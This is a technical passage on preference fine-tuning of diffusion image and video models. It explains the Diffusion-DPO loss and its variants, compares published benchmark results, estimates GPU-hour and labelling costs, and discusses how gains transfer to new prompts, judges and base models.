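When training starts, the two networks are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Suppose that some updates later the errors on one pair are:

| Image | Reference model's error | Trained model's error | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 0.1000 | 0.0998 | −0.0002 |
| Rejected | 0.1200 | 0.1201 | +0.0001 |

The bracket is −0.0002 − 0.0001 = −0.0003. With β̄ = 5,000, the number inside S (the logit) is 1.5 and the loss is about 0.20. With β̄ = 2,000, the logit is 0.6 and the loss is about 0.44. The loss depends only on how each error changes from the reference network's, so it doesn't matter that both networks find the rejected image harder to denoise.

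The gradient lowers the error on the preferred image and raises it on the rejected one. Its size is proportional to β̄ · S(−logit). At β̄ = 5,000, this weight falls 64% in the example, from 2,500 at the start to about 912. At β̄ = 2,000, it falls 29%, from 1,000 to about 709. A high β̄ therefore keeps the model close to the base, because a pair loses most of its influence after the model changes only slightly.

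Li and colleagues' *Linear-DPO* argues that this fading suits language models but stops an image model's training before it has refined the details. It replaces the S-shaped weight with a straight line that never falls quite to zero. It also attributes the tiny learning rates in this field, such as 10⁻⁸, to the large β̄. Kang, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*, found that raising the rate from 10⁻⁸ to 5 × 10⁻⁸ made the model collapse. But Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToPO*, trained Diffusion-DPO at 10⁻⁵ without a collapse. Some papers may be quoting the rate before the software multiplies it by the batch size, since 10⁻⁸ times a batch of 2,048 is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. It is worth checking whether a published rate includes this scaling before copying it.

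Another weakness of the loss is that it depends only on the difference between the two changes in error. If the error rose by 0.0001 on the preferred image and by 0.0004 on the rejected image, the loss would be the same as in the example, even though the model had got worse at denoising both.

### Where the preference enters

People's preferences enter the formula only through the labels that mark one image as preferred. If we swapped the labels in the example, the logit at β̄ = 5,000 would change from 1.5 to −1.5, the loss would rise to 1.70, and the next update would push the model in the opposite direction. When preferences change, a developer training on pairs needs new labels or new pairs, while one using a reward score can replace the program that computes it.

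Relabelling takes less work because it reuses the images, but it only works if the images in each pair differ in the quality that now matters. Most of the old pairs held by the team with the pop-art client probably contain no pop art, so marking which image looks more like pop art would add little information. The team would do better to generate new images and collect choices between them.

Most of the experiments below use Pick-a-Pic v2, a larger version of the dataset that Kirstain and colleagues collected. Without ties, which make up about 12% of the comparisons, it has 851,293 pairs from 58,960 prompts, about 14 per prompt. The images came from a test version of SDXL (a larger successor to Stable Diffusion 1.5) and from Dreamlike, a fine-tuned version of 1.5, according to Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) in *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment*.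 A newer alternative, HPDv3, has 1.17 million annotated pairs, according to *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance*.

Cheng Xian, Li and colleagues (2025) warn in *Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs* that old preference pairs may stop being effective when the base model changes. Li and colleagues' 2025 experiments provide some evidence against this. Diffusion-DPO raised the ImageReward score of the much newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 0.98 to 1.22 on Pick-a-Pic prompts.

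### Variants that need different data

Many variants keep the basic idea but change what the developer has to collect:

| Method | Training data | Other models needed |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO | Stored image pairs | Reference model |
| MaPO | Stored image pairs | None |
| Diffusion-KTO | Single images marked good or bad | Reference model |
| D3PO | New pairs from the current model, ranked by people or a reward model | Reference model |
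| TailorPO | New noisy images from the current model | Reference model and reward model |
| TDPO | Images with one correct and one altered caption | Reference model |

Diffusion-KTO, named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, compares each image's implicit reward with a running benchmark that estimates how far the model has moved from the reference model. Training pushes the rewards of good images above the benchmark and those of bad images below it. The method doesn't need paired comparisons, so a website that records only likes and dislikes could use it.

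MaPO drops the reference model, which saves two of the four network runs, but it still needs preference pairs. Liu and colleagues say it is meant to make training more robust when the preference data don't resemble the model's own output.

D3PO generates its own pairs and records the real denoising steps, so it doesn't need to approximate them with the forward process. However, it has to run rollouts, and a person or a model has to rank the new images. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Alignment Framework for Diffusion Models with Intermediate-Step Preference Ranking*, raise two objections to D3PO. An early noisy image can still turn into many different pictures, so the label on one finished picture is poor evidence about that early step. The two paths also pass through different noisy images, which can tilt the gradient towards the rejected path.

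Ren and colleagues' alternative, TailorPO, starts both candidates for the next step from the same noisy image. It predicts the finished picture from each candidate and ranks the predictions with an ordinary reward model, whereas an earlier method, SPO, trained a special reward model for noisy images. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the LAION aesthetic score with 10,000 samples and simple animal prompts. The base model scored 5.79, SPO 5.89, D3PO 6.46 and TailorPO 6.66. DDPO scored 6.57. Once a reward model is available, turning its scores into pairs seems to add little by itself.

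ToPO also treats some denoising steps differently from others, but it works from stored pairs and needs no reward model. Xu and colleagues give the example of a prompt for a robot with the number 42 on its chest. One image may win because the number is legible, but Diffusion-DPO spreads its update over the whole picture and all timesteps. ToPO adds the same noise to both images and measures where and when the reference model's errors differ between the two. It then uses the network's links between words and image regions to give more weight to differences in the things the prompt mentions.

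TDPO trains on pairs of captions instead of pairs of images. Cheng Xian and colleagues take a captioned image and ask a language model to alter the caption, for example by changing "inside" to "outside". The diffusion model then learns to prefer the correct caption for that image. The basic version damaged image quality after several steps, so they capped the error term for the wrong caption.

In the main test, TDPO used a million captioned images, and Diffusion-DPO used the same images paired with worse ones that a model generated from the altered captions. TDPO's images scored higher on ImageReward than those of Stable Diffusion 1.5 for 82% of the HPSv2 prompts, against 70% for Diffusion-DPO. A second test compared TDPO with models trained on Pick-a-Pic's human labels. TDPO did better than Diffusion-DPO on ImageReward (76% against 64%) and about the same on PickScore (71% against 72%).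 However, TDPO trained on the winning images here, so it still benefited from people's choices. Altered captions can teach a model to follow prompts more closely, but they give it little information about which of two equally accurate images people find more attractive.

### Head-to-head results

Li and colleagues' 2025 paper compares several methods on Pick-a-Pic prompts. It also introduces DMPO, which changes the loss so that the model concentrates on the most preferred kinds of image instead of trying to cover all of them. The PickScores here are multiplied by 100:

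| Method | SD 1.5 PickScore | SD 1.5 ImageReward | SDXL PickScore | SDXL ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20.66 | −0.15 | 22.03 | 0.51 |
| Ordinary training on preferred images | 21.24 | 0.50 | 22.24 | 0.58 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 21.06 | 0.08 | 22.56 | 0.76 |
| Diffusion-KTO | 21.20 | 0.53 | – | – |
| MaPO | – | – | 22.13 | 0.62 |
| DMPO | 21.65 | 0.54 | 22.64 | 0.86 |

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the simplest method, ordinary denoising training on only the preferred images, beats Diffusion-DPO. On SDXL, Diffusion-DPO does better. *Arena as Offline Reward* (2026) found the same reversal, with ordinary training lowering SDXL's ImageReward score from 0.74 to 0.60 and Diffusion-DPO raising it to 0.84. The likely reason is that many Pick-a-Pic images are better than what Stable Diffusion 1.5 can make but no better than SDXL's own, so copying them helps only the weaker model. Diffusion-DPO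 learns from the difference between two images, which can still be useful when neither is good enough to copy. For an old or weak base model, ordinary training on the preferred images is therefore the better method to try first.

These tables favour the new method in each paper. Li and colleagues chose the best DMPO model from their training run but used other researchers' released models for Diffusion-DPO, Diffusion-KTO and MaPO. Kang and colleagues retrained Diffusion-DPO and Diffusion-KTO on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and measured how often each model beat the base model, averaged over five automatic scores. Diffusion-DPO won 69% of the time, Diffusion-KTO 74%, and ordinary training on preferred images 77%. Updating the reference model during training, but freezing it before it drifted too far from the base, raised Diffusion-DPO to 77%. Also giving extra weight to the early denoising steps raised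 it to 79%.

Xu and colleagues ran a more tightly controlled comparison, training ToPO and Diffusion-DPO three times each with the same starting model, data order, optimiser and 500 updates. On SDXL, ToPO raised the average ImageReward score from 0.93 to 1.03 and the HPSv2 score from 0.300 to 0.314, while PickScore and the aesthetic score were slightly lower. In a blind study with 16 people, participants preferred ToPO's images to Diffusion-DPO's in 63% of comparisons.

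The gap on Stable Diffusion 1.5 was much larger, with ImageReward scores of 0.81 for ToPO and 0.25 for Diffusion-DPO. But both runs reportedly started from a model already trained on the preferred images, and that model scores 0.64. Either Diffusion-DPO undid much of the earlier training or the paper describes the set-up incorrectly, so the SDXL result is safer to rely on.

Kang and colleagues also tested whether the implicit reward ranks the preferred image higher in 5,000 pairs from the validation set. The released Diffusion-DPO model was right 48% of the time and Diffusion-KTO 51%, no better than guessing. Their own version reached 60%. These models generate images that score better, but their implicit rewards don't reliably predict which of two unseen images people preferred. A developer who trains on pairs still needs a separate reward model, or people, to judge the results.

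## Working out what a training run will cost

Four papers from 2025 and 2026 report preference fine-tuning runs that took between 2 and 384 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour. A developer can estimate the GPU-hours for a new run fairly well by timing a few training steps. The number of runs a project will need is harder to predict and has more effect on the total.

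### The parts of the bill

The three main families of training method spend their compute differently:

| Cost | Policy gradient | Backpropagation through the reward | Stored preference pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | Many, often a group per prompt | Usually one per prompt | None |
| Gradient calculation | Through each trained denoising step | Through the reward model, the decoder and the last few steps | At one noise level per image |
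| Reward queries | One per rollout | One per rollout, with gradients | None |
| New human labels when preferences change | Only if no existing reward fits | Only if no existing reward fits | Yes, unless a reward model can label the pairs |

All three families also need memory, evaluation and usually a search over settings such as β.

Generating training images (rollouts) can take up nearly all of the training time. *Self-NPO* (2025) uses a model's own images to train a deliberately worse copy of it, so that generation can steer away from what the copy would produce. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, 1,000 updates took 10.4 GPU-hours when the program ran all 25 denoising steps for each image, and 2 GPU-hours when it ran at most five and predicted the finished image from there. The total time fell by about the same proportion as the number of steps, so very little of it can have gone to anything other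 than generating images.

The choice of reward matters less, unless the reward is slow to compute. Li and colleagues, who developed TMPO, trained FLUX.1-dev on several rewards, generating 216 images per iteration. An iteration took 68.3 seconds with PickScore alone and 72.1 seconds, only 6% longer, with HPS-v2.1 and ImageReward added. With GenEval, which runs an object detector on every image, it took 91.9 seconds, 35% longer than with PickScore alone. The prompts also differed, so the detector may not explain the whole gap. The detector ran as a separate service that the training program queried over the network, so the cost of a similar setup includes the service's hardware.

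Some reward models are larger than the model they train. *Diffusion-DRF* (2026) fine-tunes Wan2.1, a video model with 1.3 billion parameters. It feeds each generated video, with questions about it, to Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model with seven billion parameters, and backpropagates from the answers. Smaller reward models take less compute but raised scores less. On VBench-2.0, a set of automatic tests for video, the base model scored 52.99. Training with a one-billion-parameter reward model raised that to 53.10, a three-billion one to 53.72, and the seven-billion one to 55.38.

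Memory affects which GPUs a developer has to rent. Diffusion-DRF used 75 GB on each of its 80 GB cards, even after saving memory by training a lighter decoder, showing the critic only 10 of each video's 49 frames, recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them, and backpropagating through only the last few denoising steps. Flow-GRPO, a policy-gradient method that doesn't need gradients from the reward model, still used 68 GB on the same machine, so switching to it would not have allowed much smaller cards.

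Training on stored pairs needs memory for two copies of the network, the trained one and the reference. *DeRaDiff* (Manujith, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) trained SDXL with Diffusion-DPO on two 80 GB A100s. Each GPU processed one pair at a time and added up the gradients from 64 pairs before each update, which gave a total batch of 128. This technique, called gradient accumulation, allows a large batch on a few GPUs, but each update takes longer.

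### From seconds per step to GPU-hours

The compute for a run follows from three numbers:

GPU-hours = GPUs × seconds per step × steps / 3,600

For Diffusion-DRF, this gives 16 × 23.73 × 1,500 / 3,600, or about 158 GPU-hours. The 16 GPUs work in parallel, so the run takes just under ten hours. *Diffusion-DRF* compares this with two other methods on the same machine, base model and training data. VideoAlign is a reward model trained on human preferences between videos, and here its score supplies the gradient.

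| Method | Seconds per step | Steps | GPU-hours | VBench-2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | – | – | 52.99 |
| VideoAlign reward | 22.50 | 500 | 50 | 53.55 |
| Flow-GRPO | 75.00 | 500 | 167 | 50.64 |
| Diffusion-DRF | 23.73 | 1,500 | 158 | 55.38 |

Flow-GRPO took the most compute and left the model worse than it started, at least on this benchmark. Each of its steps takes about three times as long because it generates a group of videos for every prompt. Diffusion-DRF and the VideoAlign reward take almost the same time per step, but Diffusion-DRF used three times the GPU-hours because its scores kept improving for longer.

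These figures only count training up to the checkpoint with the best score. A developer would use more compute, because nobody knows in advance that step 1,500 will be the best one. The paper reports that Diffusion-DRF collapses beyond about 3,000 steps, and training that far to find the peak would use 316 GPU-hours. The researchers also repeated the run three times to measure how much the result varied, which takes at least 475 GPU-hours. The figures also leave out preparing the training data and training the lighter decoder.

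The formula also reproduces the figures for TMPO. With PickScore as the reward, 8 GPUs × 68.3 seconds × 500 iterations comes to 76 GPU-hours, the total Li and colleagues report. We can also use it to estimate the totals they don't give. Flow-GRPO took 108.9 seconds per iteration in the same test, so 500 iterations would take 121 GPU-hours.

The best approach is to time about 20 steps on the GPUs that will do the work, after the program has finished loading. The total number of steps is harder to choose. The step count from a published run with a similar model and reward is a reasonable starting point, and it makes sense to budget for twice as many in case the score is still rising at that point.

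### What published runs took

The table below also lists how many examples each run processed and how much GPU time each example took, both calculated from the papers' settings.

| Run | Reported by | GPUs | Examples | GPU-seconds per example | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO, released weights | *Self-NPO* | 16 A100 | 4.1 million pairs | 0.34 | 384 |
| Diffusion-DPO on SDXL, one β | Manujith and colleagues | 2 A100 | 3.8 million pairs | 0.32 | 336 |
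| TMPO on FLUX.1-dev, GenEval | Li and colleagues | 8, type not named | 216,000 images | 3.4 | 204 |
| TMPO on FLUX.1-dev, PickScore | Li and colleagues | 8, type not named | 108,000 images | 2.5 | 76 |
| TMPO on FLUX.1-dev, text rendering | Li and colleagues | 8, type not named | 54,000 images | 2.8 | 42 |
| Diffusion-DRF on Wan2.1 | *Diffusion-DRF* | 16 A100 | 24,000 videos | 24 | 158 |

The two Diffusion-DPO runs took the most compute, although they are the only ones in the table that needed no rollouts. They processed about 36 times as many examples as TMPO's PickScore run. Reusing stored images makes it easy to go through millions of them. In their survey, Liu and colleagues rate reinforcement learning as using more compute, which is right per example, since TMPO spends about eight times as long on an image as Diffusion-DPO does on a pair.

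The number of pairs is partly a choice. Manujith and colleagues also trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 for 2,000 updates with a batch size of 64, or 128,000 pairs. At the SDXL run's speed, that would take about 11 GPU-hours, and the smaller model should be faster. Whether such a short run is enough depends on the model and the data, so checking the scores during training is better than committing to 336 GPU-hours at the start.

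There are several reasons not to read the table as a ranking:

- TMPO trained LoRA weights at 512 by 512 pixels and used six denoising steps per rollout. Evaluation used 28 steps. Training at full length or at a higher resolution would take much longer.
- The figure for Diffusion-DPO's released weights is second-hand. *Self-NPO* takes it from the project's GitHub page and doesn't say which base model it refers to.
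- The SDXL row assumes that the run used all 30,000 of its permitted updates. If it stopped early, each pair took longer than the table shows.
- The runs had different goals. A GenEval score of 0.95 and a higher PickScore are different products, and no exchange rate exists between them.

Costs are also hard to compare across different GPUs. Manujith and colleagues convert their 336 GPU-hours into about 1.9 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, which in principle allows comparison with a run on any hardware. The conversion assumes that the A100s ran at half their maximum speed throughout. A real program may be much faster or slower, so the time per step on the actual machine is more useful for budgeting.

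LoRA can reduce the compute considerably. Diffusion-NPO trains a model of what people dislike by running Diffusion-DPO with the labels swapped. According to *Self-NPO*, training all the weights this way takes 384 A100-hours, the same as Diffusion-DPO, while the LoRA version took 153.6 hours on A800s, which are similar GPUs, a 60% reduction.

Papers about complete image models can be harder to use for budgeting. The Stable Diffusion 3 paper, for example, gives the length of its preference training in iterations. Converting that to GPU-hours also requires the number of GPUs and the time per iteration.

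### Labels and evaluation

GPU-hours don't include human labor. Projects that train on Pick-a-Pic get their labels free because someone else has already collected them, but a team with a new preference, such as the one with the pop-art client, may have to pay for its own labels.

Suppose the team wants 10,000 new pairs, with three people judging each one and every judgement taking 15 seconds. That is 125 hours of work, which would cost $2,500 at $20 an hour. GPU rental prices vary between providers and change often, but at an illustrative $2 per GPU-hour, a training run of 336 GPU-hours would cost $672. The labels would therefore cost almost as much as four runs. A team that can express its preference through an existing model, for example by using CLIP to score how well an image matches the words "pop art", avoids most of the labelling cost.

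*Diffusion-DRF* replaces human labels with a model's answers. The researchers sampled 25,000 videos with captions and had a language model turn the captions into questions about content, physics and visual quality. They kept only the videos for which Qwen2.5-VL answered "yes" to every question, which left 5,077 videos and 24,252 questions. The paper calls the method "free" because it needs no human preference data or reward-model training, but notes that the computation isn't free. The method also needs a real video to match every training prompt. Without matching videos, the improvement over the base model was no larger than the variation between runs.

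Automatic evaluation adds little to the cost of fine-tuning an image model. Manujith and colleagues tested each model on 500 prompts. Even at ten seconds an image, generating 500 images takes 1.4 GPU-hours. Evaluating a video model takes longer because VBench-2.0 has 1,013 prompts, and the time adds up for a developer who tests many checkpoints.

For its human evaluation, Diffusion-DRF compared its model with the base model on 200 prompts, using three videos per prompt from each model and 16 annotators, for a total of 9,600 judgements. The annotators preferred Diffusion-DRF's model 29% of the time and the base model 17%, and called the rest ties. The difference is 12 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 19. These judgements were enough to show that the model had improved, but not to measure the improvement precisely. Halving the width of the interval would take roughly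 four times as many prompts.

At 15 seconds each, those 9,600 judgements would take 40 hours and cost $800 at the same assumed wage, more than the assumed price of the SDXL training run. *Self-NPO* ran a cheaper study with 900 votes from nine volunteers, which is enough to detect a large difference between two models but probably not a small one.

### Fifteen runs for one client

Suppose the pop-art client wants posters that score well on both pop-art style and general appeal, but can't say how much each should count. The team tries five weightings of the two rewards, each at three values of β. If every combination needs its own model, the team needs 15 runs of 336 GPU-hours each. That is 5,040 GPU-hours, which costs $10,080 at the assumed rate of $2 per GPU-hour. With two GPUs, as in the original SDXL experiment, each run takes a week and all 15 take 15 weeks.

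The 336-hour figure comes from training on stored pairs, so this budget assumes the team can label the pairs automatically by scoring both images with each mixture of rewards. If the team used TMPO instead and each run took 76 GPU-hours, as with PickScore, the total would be 1,140 GPU-hours. The choice of method therefore changes the total by a factor of more than four. With either method, training all 15 combinations takes 15 times as many GPU-hours as training one.

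Other costs grow with the number of models too:

| Plan | Runs | GPU-hours at 336 per run | Price at $2 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One objective | 1 | 336 | $672 |
| Three strengths, one weighting | 3 | 1,008 | $2,016 |
| Three strengths, five weightings | 15 | 5,040 | $10,080 |
| The same, with each run repeated three times | 45 | 15,120 | $30,240 |

Without repeated runs, it is hard to tell a better setting from a lucky one. The cost of human evaluation also grows with the number of models. Giving each of the 15 models a study like Diffusion-DRF's would cost another $12,000, more than training them. It would be more sensible to eliminate most of the models using automatic scores and a quick look at the images, then pay people to compare the best two or three.

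Manujith and colleagues trained SDXL at six values of β, the regularisation strength, from 500 to 10,000. At 336 GPU-hours per run, that would take 2,016 GPU-hours, and four more settings they added at the lower end bring the total to 3,360. In the first six runs, the weakest regularisation gave a PickScore of 0.2273 and images that showed signs of reward hacking, while the other five runs all scored between 0.2308 and 0.2314. A sweep of two or three well-spaced values would have found a setting that scored about as well as the best one. However, the team wouldn't have known that beforehand, and models with nearly equal scores can still produce images that look different.

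The team could also search in two stages, first trying three strengths with one weighting and then trying the other four weightings at the best strength. This takes seven runs (2,352 GPU-hours) instead of 15, but the best strength for one weighting may not suit another.

Cutting every run short also saves compute, but it can favour the wrong setting. In *Diffusion-DRF*, training with the VideoAlign reward reached its best score at step 500 and then declined, while the paper's own method kept improving until step 1,500. A version of the method with longer explanations from the critic did well early on and scored 54.85 after 2,000 steps, but fell to 51.89 after 3,000, below the base model. Short runs are more reliable for ruling out settings that fail immediately than for choosing between those that work.

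### Is that expensive?

A single preference run takes very little compute compared with pretraining. Stable Diffusion 1 took 150,000 A100-hours to train, according to its model card. The 384 GPU-hours for Diffusion-DPO's released weights are about 0.25% of that, and all 15 runs for the pop-art client would come to 3.4%. SDXL is larger than Stable Diffusion 1, so its pretraining probably took more compute, and the true percentages for the SDXL runs are probably lower.

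Most developers who fine-tune a model, however, download the base model and never pay for its pretraining, so they need to know whether a fine-tuning run fits their own budget and deadline. A run of 336 GPU-hours takes less than a day for a company with 16 A100s but a week for a student with two. If the student gets a setting wrong, repeating the run takes another week.

The claim that preference fine-tuning is expensive is therefore weak for one model with one fixed objective, but much stronger when there are many objectives. *Personalize at Test Time* fitted separate rewards for 631 users of Pick-a-Pic. Training a separate SDXL model for each user, at 336 GPU-hours per model, would take about 212,000 GPU-hours, which is more than the pretraining of Stable Diffusion 1. Even at TMPO's 76 GPU-hours per model, it would take about 48,000. If those users' tastes changed, or a better base model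 came out, the training would have to be repeated.

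## Checking what the fine-tuned model has learned and where it carries over

A rising training score means the model has improved on the training prompts according to the reward it trained on. A team that wants to reuse the model also needs to know whether the improvement holds for new prompts, whether a different judge (a person or another reward model) would agree, and whether any of it carries over to a newer base model. The evidence that fine-tuning "transfers poorly" differs a lot between these questions. Fine-tuning may also have changed the images in unwanted ways that the reward score doesn't reveal.

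### New prompts

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of prompts often changes the output for many other prompts. Black and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 for high LAION aesthetic scores using the names of 45 common animals as prompts. They measured the scores of images of 38 other animals and 50 ordinary objects, such as toasters and coffee cups. The improvement carried over very well to the new animals and less well to the objects.

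In another experiment, they rewarded the model for matching prompts that combined the 45 animals with three activities: riding a bike, playing chess and washing dishes. The model also improved on new activities, as in "a duck taking an exam", but the evidence is a set of example images without scores. Some transfer must also have happened during training. The base model never drew "a dolphin riding a bike", so training on that prompt alone would have had no successes to reward.

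*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* measures transfer more precisely. The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 with DRaFT-LV, which backpropagates through the reward, and scored every model with HPSv2 on the same test prompts. The last column shows each model's gain as a share of the largest gain.

| Training reward | Training prompts | HPSv2 score | Share of the gain |
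|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 0.2695 | – |
| HPSv2 | HPSv2 dataset | 0.3536 | 100% |
| HPSv2 | Pick-a-Pic | 0.3349 | 78% |
| PickScore | HPSv2 dataset | 0.2870 | 21% |

Changing the training prompts reduced the gain by about a fifth, but the loss varied by image type. The model trained on Pick-a-Pic prompts kept about 80% of the gain or slightly more on animation, concept art and paintings, but only 64% on photographs, so a team should separately test each kind of image it plans to make.

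*Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* argues that large-scale Diffusion-DPO overfits its training data and may behave erratically on unfamiliar prompts. The direct evidence comes from a toy problem with eight clusters of points on a plane, four labelled good and four bad. After a small diffusion model had learned all eight clusters, the researchers trained it with Diffusion-DPO. With enough training, the generated points collapsed onto only some of the clusters. The paper reports that the probability of the good points fell along with that of the bad ones, which the loss permits. Ordinary training on the good points remained stable.

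The toy problem shows one way training can fail, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in a large image model. The paper's tests on SDXL are more informative. They measure win rate, the share of prompts on which the fine-tuned model's image scores higher than the base model's image from the same starting noise. Averaged over six automatic judges, Diffusion-DPO's win rate was 66.3% on Pick-a-Pic test prompts, 65.8% on HPSv2 prompts and 64.0% on PartiPrompts, a separate benchmark.

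The average declined only slightly, but the PickScore win rate fell from 71.7% on Pick-a-Pic prompts to 64.0% on PartiPrompts, a loss of about a third of the model's advantage over an even 50%. The ImageReward win rate rose from 65.8% to 69.7%. All three prompt sets were new to the model, so these figures can't show how much better it does on its training prompts.

The evidence for a DPO generalisation gap is stronger for the implicit reward than for image generation. Kang and colleagues found that the implicit reward ranks unseen pairs no better than chance, but a model that ranks new images poorly may still generate them well.

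A few hundred prompts are enough to detect a collapse in win rate on a new kind of prompt. With 400 prompts and a win rate near 66%, the 95% margin of error is about five percentage points either way, which is too wide to detect a loss of two points.

### New judges

The DRaFT model trained on PickScore achieved only 21% of the possible HPSv2 gain. The paper says that its methods transfer "fairly well" across rewards. This claim has some support, since the model's score of 0.2870 was higher than the 0.2773 of an early version of SDXL, a much larger model.

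But PickScore and HPSv2 are closely related. Both are fine-tuned versions of the same network, OpenCLIP-H, an open version of CLIP. We can write the two scores as

PickScore = q + s + a  
HPSv2 = q + s + b

where q is quality that people would recognise, s is the error that both judges share, and a and b are the errors specific to each. Training on PickScore can raise q, s or a. If HPSv2 rises as well, the model has probably done more than exploit errors specific to PickScore. The rise could still come from s, for example if both judges inherited a taste for saturated colours from OpenCLIP.

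Success on a related judge also gives little reason to expect success on a different objective. Black and colleagues' rewards for small and large image files are exact opposites, so a model that improves on one gets worse on the other. A new client's objective will usually fall between a near copy of the old reward and its opposite.

It is more informative to score one model with several judges. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* does this for publicly released SDXL models. The table gives win rates against the base model on Pick-a-Pic test prompts, in per cent:

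| Method | PickScore | HPSv2 | HPSv3 | Aesthetic | CLIP | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO | 72 | 78 | 68 | 53 | 62 | 66 |
| MaPO | 56 | 65 | 62 | 68 | 50 | 68 |
| SPO | 89 | 83 | 96 | 82 | 33 | 79 |

SPO, which ranks intermediate images with a special reward model, has the highest average by far. But on CLIP's measure of fit to the prompt, it beats the base model only about a third of the time, and its win rate was nearly the same on the other two prompt sets (33% and 32%). SPO seems to have made images more attractive but less faithful to the prompt. The average over six judges hides this because appearance strongly affects most of their scores.

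HPSv3 is a useful check because it is built on Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model, and so doesn't inherit OpenCLIP's errors. It was also trained on human choices, so it isn't fully independent. Still, Diffusion-DPO's 68% on HPSv3 is better evidence of a real improvement than its 78% on HPSv2.

Automatic judges can also give consistent results that don't match people's preferences. In the same paper's human study, 20 participants looked at images from six systems for each of 55 prompts and picked between one and three favourites. The base model received 208 votes, Diffusion-DPO 324 and MaPO 197. MaPO had won 62% of the automatic comparisons on average, but people chose it no more often than the base model. Participants may have favoured the most distinctive of the six images, so a direct comparison of two models could have given a different result.

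A sensible minimum is one judge built on a different network, one that measures fit to the prompt, and a small human comparison. At least one judge should play no part in choosing the checkpoint. If a team tests 20 checkpoints and keeps the one with the best HPSv3 score, HPSv3 has become part of the objective and is no longer an independent check.

### New base models

Moving to a new base model raises separate questions about the judge, the fine-tuned model's predictions and its weights.

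Reward models are the easiest part to move to another image generator. PickScore and similar models take a finished picture as input, so they work with any generator. The exception is a reward model that works in a diffusion model's latent space, the compressed form in which the model stores an image before a decoder turns it into pixels. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a model, DiNa-LRM, built from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. It adds noise to the compressed image, runs part of the diffusion network on it, and uses a small extra network to turn the internal features into a score.

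DiNa-LRM learned from about 800,000 preference pairs. Adding noise hides some of the reasons for a person's choice, so its formula for preferences becomes less certain as the noise level t rises from 0 to 1:

P(x_w preferred to x_l) = Φ( [r(x_w) − r(x_l)] / √(2 · (2t² + 0.01)) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and plays the same role as the S-shaped curve in Bradley–Terry. If one image scores half a point higher than another, the formula gives an almost 100% probability that it is preferred when there is no noise, 73% at t = 0.4 and 62% at t = 0.8. Training therefore doesn't require the model to make confident predictions about images that are mostly noise. Across four test sets, DiNa-LRM agreed with human choices 71.5% of the time, compared with 69.5% for PickScore and 74.8% for HPSv3. Fine-tuning with DiNa-LRM used 51% less peak memory than fine-tuning with HPSv3 because DiNa-LRM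 skips the decoder.

Liu and colleagues then used the Medium-based reward model to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. PickScore, which they kept out of training, rose along with the reward. This worked because Medium and Large share a latent space. With a different encoder, the same latent values would represent a different picture, and the researchers don't claim the reward model would transfer. They used the same method for SDXL, FLUX.1-dev and Z-Image-Turbo and reached accuracies of 70–72%, but had to train a new reward model each time.

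Reusing the judge saves the work of collecting preferences and training a reward model, but Large still needed its own fine-tuning run. Reusing old preference pairs, such as the Pick-a-Pic pairs that improved Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, also requires a fine-tuning run.

Predictions can carry over without a new fine-tuning run. In *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance*, the researchers trained one copy of SDXL on preferred images and another on rejected images. They then used the difference between the two to guide KOALA, a lighter model with a different network but the same latent space. At each denoising step, the program computes

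KOALA's prediction + w · (preferred copy's prediction − rejected copy's prediction)

where w sets the strength of the push. This raised KOALA's results on PickScore, ImageReward, CLIP and HPSv2 without any training of KOALA itself. It also helped SDXL models that had already had preference fine-tuning, raising MaPO's average win rate from 62% to 72% on Pick-a-Pic prompts.

This approach saves training but slows generation, because every step runs three networks. On SDXL, generation took three times as long. KOALA's main attraction is its speed, and running two copies of SDXL beside it would more than cancel that advantage.

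Weights are harder to move. A LoRA correction B·A can't go directly into a model whose layers have different shapes. If the layers match in shape, the correction will load, but it was trained to work with the old base model's weights and may not have the same effect on the new ones.

A LoRA may also transfer poorly to few-step models, which are distilled to do in perhaps four steps what the original does in 30 or more. Each step then changes the image much more than the steps the LoRA encountered in training. The number of steps may not be a barrier in itself, since Flow-GRPO and TMPO both train on short rollouts and keep their gains at full length. But in both cases the base weights stayed the same, while distillation changes them as well as the number of steps.

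A team can test whether a particular LoRA carries over to a new base model by generating images for the same 500 prompts with the old base model, the old model plus the LoRA, the new base model, and the new model plus the LoRA. If the LoRA carries over, the gain on the new model should be close to the gain on the old one. At ten seconds an image, the test takes about 5.6 GPU-hours, compared with 336 for repeating the SDXL run. Xie and colleagues state that alignment "must be redone" after a base-model update, which is a reasonable warning about the weights but too strong for the judge and the data.

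### Reward over-optimisation

The standard test for over-optimisation is to track a second score that the model isn't trained on. Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on DiNa-LRM's score and used PickScore as the second score. In a 150-step run with ReFL, both scores rose. In longer training with a fast version of Flow-GRPO, PickScore eventually stalled or fell. By step 780, the model was adding people to scenes that didn't call for them, and its images were drifting towards an anime style.

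The training reward had also levelled off or begun to fluctuate by then, so someone looking only for the textbook pattern, in which the training reward keeps climbing while the second judge's score falls, could have missed the problem. A plateau in the second judge's score is already a good reason to inspect the images.

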